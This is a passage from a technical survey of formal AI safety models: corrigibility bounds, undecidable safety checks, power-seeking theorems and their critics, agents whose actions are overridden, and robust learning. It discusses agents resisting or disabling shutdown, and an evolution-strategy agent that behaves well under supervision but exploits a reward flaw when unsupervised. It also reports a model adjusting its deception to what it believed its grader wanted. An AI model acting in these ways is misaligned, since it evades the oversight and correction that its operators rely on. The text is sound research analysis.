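The second guarantee provides little assurance against loss of control. The meter cannot rise above 1, so the bound is tightest for a level just below 1, where it is still exp(−1/20), or 0.95, for ten steps and 0.995 for 100 steps. It is weak because the proof allows the meter to move across its full range in one step. If no step could move the meter by more than 0.1, the same inequality would give a bound of 0.007 for ten steps.

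The third guarantee can ensure a net benefit only if the errors are zero and g equals B, meaning that the expected task reward is at its maximum in every situation. The task reward never exceeds B, so g cannot either, and g − B is at most zero. This guarantee would be easy to improve for some tasks. The proof assumes that shutdown might be worth as much as B at every step. If shutdown were always worth 0, an agent with no errors and a positive g would always have a net benefit.

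The one-step theorem passes these checks, as does the claim that an agent with no errors never fails over any number of steps, as long as γ is low enough for the margins to exceed ε₀. The one-step bound could also be applied separately at each step if the agent considered only the current step and its errors always stayed within the limits. The risks would then add up instead of multiplying. In the example, the bound on total risk would be 14% for ten steps, and keeping the risk below 1% over 500 steps would require a combined error below 7 × 10⁻⁵. Such an agent would not plan ahead, so its task reward would have to reflect how each step helps with later ones.

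Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five objectives in language models, such as testing factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. He calls the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version, but says in the February 2026 version that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Checking an arbitrary agent

These guarantees apply to an agent that has the five objectives. If an attacker might have replaced those objectives, someone has to check the resulting agent, but Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

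The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable. For any program, we can build an agent that runs it step by step, does nothing else while it is running, and disables its off switch if the program stops. This agent misbehaves exactly when the program stops, so a general safety checker would solve the halting problem. This result differs from the undecidability of POMDP planning, which concerns whether a good enough policy exists, because here the policy is already given.

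A checker can still confirm that some agents are unsafe by simulating them until they misbehave. But if an agent hasn't misbehaved after a million steps, the checker cannot generally determine whether it will later. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, as long as the agents can consult the same records.

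Some agents can still be checked despite the theorem. If the agent and its environment have finitely many joint states, a program can follow every possible transition from the start and see whether any path leads to a violation. A realistic system may have far too many states for this to be practical.

### What sampling can certify

A time limit of H steps makes the question decidable if each random choice has finitely many outcomes, because those steps can then go in only finitely many ways. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised program can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The program simulates the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average of the noisy results is below 1/4.

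This test cannot show that an agent has zero probability of misbehaving. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would almost certainly pass a test with many runs. The proof guarantees that the average is probably within 1/2 of the true probability, so a pass rules out only agents that misbehave in at least 75% of runs.

A lower threshold and more runs would improve the test, but no finite number of runs can show that the risk is zero. Even without the noise, n clean runs show only that the risk is probably below about 3/n.

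A cleverer test is unlikely to make the claim hold. Suppose an agent guesses random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehaves only if its guess makes the formula true. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast randomised algorithm can solve such problems in general. With 100 variables and a single solution, the agent would misbehave about once in 10³⁰ runs.

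To certify that the probability of a violation is zero, a checker has to examine the agent's possible behaviour directly. For a small model, the recursion from the first section calculates the exact probability of a violation within H steps, which is zero only if no possible sequence of H transitions leads to a violation.

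## Power-seeking theorems in finite decision processes

Whether an agent gains by staying on depends on its reward function. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis (2012) holds that some means, such as survival and resources, help with so many goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for finite MDPs. They keep the states, actions and transitions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

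### One way to stop and three ways to go on

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hall with three exits. Switching off and taking any of the exits each lead to a state that lasts forever. The agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them before it acts.

A far-sighted agent, with γ close to 1, cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown in one case in four. For smaller γ, the reward for the step in the hall also matters, and the chance that shutdown is best is 1/2 − γ/4, or 27.5% at γ = 0.9.

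Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average optimal value over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. In the example, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single reward. The hall has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three rewards, so entering it counts as "seeking power".

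These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the reward were certain to be 1 in the off state and 0 everywhere else, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by counting relabellings, the different ways of reassigning a reward function's values to the states. "Most" reward functions favour an option if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favour that option as favour the alternative.

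Rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 can be assigned to the four lasting states in 24 ways. The off state gets 0.9 in six of them, so a far-sighted agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. For other rewards, the proof uses the fact that whenever the off state is strictly best, swapping its reward with that of another lasting state makes that state best. The three possible swaps give different assignments, so at least three assignments favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

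The count excludes ties. If three of the four rewards are 1 and the last is 0, shutdown is worse than staying on in one relabelling and equally good in the other three. By this count, most reward functions "favour" staying on, although the agent has no reason to resist being switched off in three of the four cases.

### The two theorems

Turner and colleagues prove two main results that hold for every discount factor:

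- **More options mean more power.** If everything an agent can do from one state is also possible from a second state once we rename the states, the second has at least as much POWER under most relabellings.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If one action allows everything that another allows, again after renaming, it is optimal for most relabellings, provided the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions.

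The match must include timing, and the hall's lasting outcomes begin one step later than shutdown's, so the hall does not contain an exact copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues cover such cases with further theorems for agents that maximise average reward per step, for which a short delay makes no difference. These theorems imply that such agents tend not to end up in any given lasting state. For example, a robot tends not to idle forever on one particular spot in a room, though it may pass through that spot. It cannot leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid shutdown altogether.

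More POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. The same numbers arise if the first action leads to a lobby, where the agent can stay or go on to a room with two lasting outcomes, and the second leads straight to the room. The lobby adds an option, but it only delays any agent that doesn't want to stay there.

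POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win, since they don't know which ticket to pick. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER for limited agents. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows how to reach three of five lasting outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, which rises to 5/6 when it learns to reach the other two.

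### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead to one kind of outcome, rearranging those settings makes it lead to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with n settings that avoid it, and no two share a match, then settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it by at least n to 1. In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left means death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple, so n is 2.

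The condition covers agents that learn by trial and error, but also a procedure that ignores rewards and picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random. That procedure survives two-thirds of the time, so by this definition it tends to seek power. Here "seek" describes where a procedure usually ends up and doesn't imply that it has an aim.

A learning algorithm can be retargeted only if it is capable enough to reach different goals. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If an algorithm can reach both, swapping their rewards changes whether it leaves the first room. DQN, an older algorithm, never finds the way out, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that capable trained agents will therefore tend to seek power.

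Training shapes an agent's goals, so counting all possible goals may mislead. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the CoinRun game described earlier, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The agent then arrives in a new state, from which it can shut down but cannot return to any state it saw in training. Since the agent never visited the new states in training, their rewards are unconstrained, and the swapping argument applies again. If there are n new states ahead, and for each one the agent can make its discounted visits total more than one, then it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay meets this condition if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With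 nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

This result depends heavily on how the model assigns reward for shutdown. Turner and colleagues count the off state's reward at every later step, while Krakovna and Kramar count it only once and assume that no reward is negative. The following table applies both choices to the hall with three exits, at γ = 0.9.

| The off state pays its reward | Rewards lie between | Chance that shutdown is best |
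|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0 and 1 | 27.5% |
| Once | 0 and 1 | 0.007% |
| Once | −1 and 0 | 95% |

If every further step costs the agent something, stopping is usually the best choice.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks at random among the compatible goals, a simplification they list for future work to examine. Their reward function has a separate entry for each state, so experience in one state gives no information about the reward in another. The theorem does not model how a neural network generalises from the states it has seen.

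### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In a thesis abstract, Turner (2022) concludes from the theorems that an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of supporting fears that AI will take power from humanity. Supporting those fears would require showing that agents are likely to pursue power, and to pursue it so far that people permanently lose control, not just that power would help with many goals. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which he has many uses for but would not rob a bank to get, because other people's welfare matters too.

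The theorems concern shutdown. Resisting shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to take over, but the resistance is not evidence that it is trying to. An agent that wants to save whales would also seek POWER, because POWER is the ability to achieve whatever the agent wants. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that seeking POWER leads to gathering resources at other agents' expense.

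An agent that resisted shutdown would be a safety problem even if it had no wish to rule anyone, because people also need to be able to shut it down to deal with ordinary mistakes. Whether an agent's power limits people's power depends on how much their aims conflict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping that another suggested. All of them have complete power over the toppings at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's.

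*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models the loss of human power directly, using an MDP whose state includes the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser's suggestions. The person's power is what they can guarantee themselves, for each possible goal, whatever the adviser recommends. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, this power never rises as the share grows. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The example uses a specific reward, so we can't infer from it how many adviser goals would have this effect.

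### Dreamland

Thorstad also applies the counting argument to a case with a very different outcome, in which designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. With nine Dreamland states against the three exits, a far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards would choose Dreamland 75% of the time. With 297 states, the figure would be 99%.

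This leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by providing one. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as equivalent, Dreamland would be no more attractive than a single off state, and its chance of being best would fall back to 25%. But then the number of states does not determine what agents prefer, which also casts doubt on the original count of one off state against many others.

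A possible reply is to count only differences that a goal might plausibly be about. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards depend on the items the player holds instead of on the whole screen. Rooms without new items then add no options, and neither would more sheep in the Dreamland example. This answers that example, but someone has to decide which features matter, so the conclusion rests on an assumption about agents' goals as well as on the structure of the MDP. Thorstad says the argument needs something close to this assumption.

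### Relabelled rewards and actual agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that facts about relabelled rewards do not predict what a given agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off, even though most relabellings of its values would make it stay on. Thorstad uses an analogy to answer the reply that such an agent is lucky to have these values and could easily have had others. Suppose a person would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes greatly increases the number of relabellings under which the person would choose crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

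The theorems are most relevant to someone who knows nothing about how an agent acquired its goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking. In the hall, the ratio is three to one whether training produces agents that accept shutdown 1% or 99% of the time. Where evidence about training exists, it should therefore outweigh the count.

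Thorstad's own evidence that training instils suitable values is limited. GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act when a harmful action would earn it reward. The late version of o3 described earlier became more or less willing to deceive depending on what it believed its grader wanted. *The Veto Variable* notes that it is an open empirical question whether frontier models represent shutdown as a cost at all. Even a clear answer for one model would not test the theorems, because they allow for some goals that favour shutdown.

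Turner has also become more sceptical of arguments that count goals. His 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticises the argument that AI systems are likely to become schemers, which only pretend to share their developers' aims, because so many different goals would lead to scheming. One commenter objected that the best-known proponents of counting arguments do not endorse the version the memo criticises. The memo is about scheming, so it does not retract the power-seeking theorems. But the scheming and power-seeking arguments raise a similar question about why training should pick goals in proportion to their number.

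### A weaker tendency in decision trees

Tarsney accepts much of this criticism and asks what remains true if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. In Tarsney's model, the agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Its utilities are random, with every relabelling of the outcomes equally likely and no range of utilities ruled out, and it almost certainly cares about something. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

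If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If it covers the other's range only after the outcomes are renamed, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely.

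An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.5 to an agent, staying on is worth 0.75, and a failed attempt to stay on is worth 0. The agent will try to stay on if the chance of failure is below one in three.

Most real options open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents. For example, an agent might have two options and four possible outcomes. The first option rules out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the other three a probability of 1/6 each.

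| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

*Expected utility of each option.*

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best, so which option is more powerful depends on which kind of agent is more common. Oberman calls such assumptions about the distribution of goals the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems. He avoids them by ranking one state above another only when it allows everything the other does. This ranking cannot compare a rich person who is housebound with a poor person who can travel, because each can do things the other cannot.

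Other approaches to random goals give different results about survival. *The Veto Variable* reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but at most an even chance that an agent would promote its own survival. Tarsney expects the tendency to matter most for agents that could gain nearly complete control over outcomes, since such control would serve almost any goal. If future agents have many rivals, and pursuing power is risky and uses up resources, the tendency may be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

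### When the agent cannot see the state

Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to partial observation but do not prove that they do. A POMDP has a continuum of beliefs, so one cannot simply list the relabellings of its belief states. The rewards of different beliefs are also linked. A belief that assigns probability 1/2 to each of two states must have a reward halfway between theirs, and swapping rewards among beliefs would generally break this rule. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

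Hiding the state can remove the tendency. Suppose the agent knows the rewards behind the three exits but not which exit leads to which reward. Its expected reward from choosing an exit is the average of the three, and shutdown is better half the time instead of a quarter. If a signal leads the agent to the exit it wants with probability 0.85, and otherwise to one of the other two at random, shutdown is best 31% of the time. An agent with better observations therefore has more to lose from shutdown.

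Tarsney's results do apply to a POMDP with finitely many steps, actions and observations if only the final outcome matters, because its histories form a tree with a chance event for each observation. If the agent in the hall could still switch itself off later, entering would offer the same final outcome as immediate shutdown, plus others. A random agent would then be more likely to enter than to switch off at once, even if it could not tell the exits apart. If entering meant giving up the chance to switch off, neither option's lotteries would include the other's, and this argument would not apply.

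## Agents inside their own world and goals that no reward states

Every decision process in the preceding sections separates the agent from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards. The policy stays on the agent's side, where nothing can read or change it. Even in the shutdown models, the switch moves the world into an absorbing state without changing the policy.

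*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to someone playing a video game. The player acts only through the controller, sees only the screen and can hold the whole game in mind. A robot in the real world is made of the same material as its surroundings. People can damage, reprogram or copy it, and the world is too large to fit in its memory.

The boundary also excludes people who respond to what an agent is disposed to do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may go unpunished, but an agent with a policy of stealing would not be hired. Trying an action occasionally can therefore give misleading evidence about what would happen if the agent made it a policy.

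Newcomb's problem is the best-known case of this kind. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains 1. A predictor has already read the agent's policy and put 10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent that always takes only the closed box averages 9, and an agent that always takes both averages 2. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields exactly 1 more than taking only the closed box, because the closed box is already full or empty. A program that learns the value of each action from experience therefore drifts towards taking both. An ordinary MDP cannot represent the problem directly, because its rewards depend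 on the state and the action but not on the policy.

### When someone overrides the action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalises one way of crossing the boundary between agent and environment. Its modified-action MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can describe a supervisor who blocks dangerous moves, a faulty motor, or an inspector who reads the whole policy before letting the agent act.

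They compared four learning algorithms. Three of them estimate Q(s, a), the value of action a when it takes effect in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, but they define that value differently:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest Q in s′.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the Q of an action drawn from the agent's policy in s′.
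- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the Q of the action that actually takes effect in s′.

The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and favours those that earn more in total.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be optimal without any overrides, provided that every action keeps taking effect in every state and virtual Sarsa's random exploration fades. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. The evolution strategy tries to maximise total reward, which requires taking all overrides into account.

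In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it got the other one. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. A supervisor checked what the policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted any real run, for a reward of −3. Every one of 100 training runs per algorithm led to the same policy:

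| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and never exploited the flaw would average 1.8. The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaves well under supervision but exploits the flaw where its behaviour matters. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

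Ignoring overrides is not always safe. In one small grid world, agents could disable an off switch. In another, they could drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of their later moves were then replaced at random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The designer can fix the whisky problem by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one that took effect. The random moves then become part of the transition function, and Q-learning learns to avoid them. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work if a supervisor checked the policy's behaviour in other states.

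These agents leave the switch alone because they ignore the override. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring it is generally suboptimal, so a learner that optimises reward more directly may take the override into account. The proofs also cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Langlois and Everitt ran one test of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm related to those used to train language models, in an environment that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE scored −0.54, worse than the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignored the override. Langlois and Everitt left a general account of its behaviour to later work.

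### When the true world is not among the models

An agent too small to model its world exactly violates a second assumption, realizability, which is that the true world is one of the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem considers only two possibilities, that the tiger stays on the left or that it stays on the right, but the tiger actually moves to a random door after every sound. The sounds come from each side equally often, and the agent hears nine of them on average before one side leads by three. By then it is 99.5% sure where the tiger is, but it is wrong half the time. Its expected total reward is −54, compared with 5.2 if the tiger had stayed put.

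More evidence would only make this agent more confident. Bayes' rule compares the two hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't matter that both predict the sounds badly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent's predictions are never much worse overall than those of its best hypothesis, but here even the best hypothesis is useless for choosing a door. They add that without realizability, an agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

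Considering more hypotheses does not always solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a Bayesian agent, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI may therefore lie outside the first one's hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the same difficulty in games. Two players may each assume the other's strategy belongs to some class, but the strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. If one player adopts that strategy, the other faces an opponent it has not considered.

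### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the transition probabilities for each state and action with a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities. The agent plans as if the world always picked the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose the operator of the machine from the first section knows only that running fast breaks it with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. With γ = 0.9, running fast is worth 8.5 in the worst case and running slowly is worth 9.2, so the robust choice is to run slowly. By running slowly, the operator gives up 1.4 if the true probability is 0.10 and 4.6 if it is 0.05.

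The true probabilities only have to lie somewhere in the set, but a set wide enough to include them may make the agent useless. With γ = 0.95, an agent that allows for the tiger being behind either door at the moment of opening would never open one, because it would lose less reward by listening forever than by guessing.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies this idea to agents that learn. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can have fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people do. The agent averages over the uncertainty it can put probabilities on and assumes the worst about the rest.

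Aryal and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a choice between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives −1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a fixed probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
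|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

*In the first three rows, regret covers only the risky worlds.*

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior was almost exactly backwards. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the true world, so this experiment tests the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing model.

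### What the regret bounds cover

A robust learner does not know at the start which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they prove that an algorithm exists with regret of at most about

H √(S³AT)

apart from constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is 2,000√T. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that the guaranteed value of an episode is at most 1, which makes the bound vacuous until the agent has completed about four million episodes. Every episode starts afresh, so the theorem does not cover permanent mistakes. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and whether a fast one can match its √T growth is an open problem.

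Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a simpler problem without states. In each round, the learner picks a point x from a ball and sees an outcome y from another ball. The true hypothesis is an unknown set of linear equations linking x to the average outcome, and an adversary may choose any average that satisfies them. The learner judges each x by its worst outcome, after adding a bonus of λ times a measure of how unfamiliar that outcome is. It keeps choosing the best x until the average result differs too much from its records, then updates them and chooses again.

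There are only about log T such updates. Each adds about λ to the regret, and every round adds about 1/λ, for a total of λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes the regret grow like √T, apart from logarithms, and no learner can achieve a better rate. The two researchers had proved a bound of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. Small generalisations, such as choosing x from a solid with flat faces instead of a ball, can make the problem NP-hard.

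### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Robust planning still assumes that a reward can express the goal. The reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. It shows that some tasks have no correct Markov reward, which is a different problem from having a corrupt or badly chosen one.

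One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller one has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and paints the wall red or blue on each visit. The owner wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which is which. The robot's return is the sum of what it earns in each room, so for any Markov reward

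V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets.

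Adding the colour of the other room to the state solves the painting problem, because the robot can then receive a reward of 1 whenever it paints a different colour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why this helps by proving that a Markov reward can express preferences over histories exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. Under the fifth, putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1, so the step can weaken or erase the preference but never reverse it. The owner's preferences violate this axiom, because the owner wants the second room blue if the first is red, and red if the first is blue.

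Using several rewards also works here. One reward can count red walls and another blue walls, and the robot must average at least one of each per round trip. Of the four fixed policies, only the two acceptable ones pass. But a robot that flips a coin at the start and then paints everything red or everything blue also passes on average, although the owner would reject either result. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs, which set limits on averages like these, can violate the axioms of independence and continuity. Under independence, a coin flip between two options that are each worse than a third must also be worse than the third.

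*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions, rather than single counterexamples, for when a Markov reward can express tasks that have several objectives, depend on risk, or depend on what could happen as well as what does happen.

### What a richer state costs

Defenders of the framework can answer most of these objections by enlarging the state. If the state is the entire history, the Markov property holds automatically. A reward can then express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, because the reward at each step can be the change in the utility of the history so far. If the state also includes the agent's program, reprogramming or overriding the agent becomes an ordinary transition, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads part of the state. In this way, an analyst can write nearly any process as a POMDP.

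Treating each full history as a state makes the number of states very large. Even the two-state tiger problem has about 60 million ten-step histories, and if each counted as a state, Appel and Kosoy's bound would be vacuous until about 7 × 10²⁵ episodes. A full history also never recurs within a run, so the agent cannot learn by counting what usually follows it. Because such a model can fit any behaviour, it predicts nothing until someone decides which parts of the past matter, as Bellman did for the machine.

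The agent may also be unable to use the analyst's model. A complete model of a world that contains the agent must include a model of the agent, which Demski and Garrabrant say would have to be as big as the agent itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this relation by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

Even with unlimited memory, an agent that knows its own program has trouble comparing its options, because the Bellman equation compares what would happen under each action and the program already determines which action the agent will take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking $10 would yield nothing, it takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is then true, because its premise is false and in logic anything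 follows from a false premise. They use Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to show that an agent which searches long enough will find such a proof and take the $5. An analyst avoids the problem by putting different programs into the same world and comparing the results, but the agent cannot make this comparison from outside because it is one of those programs.
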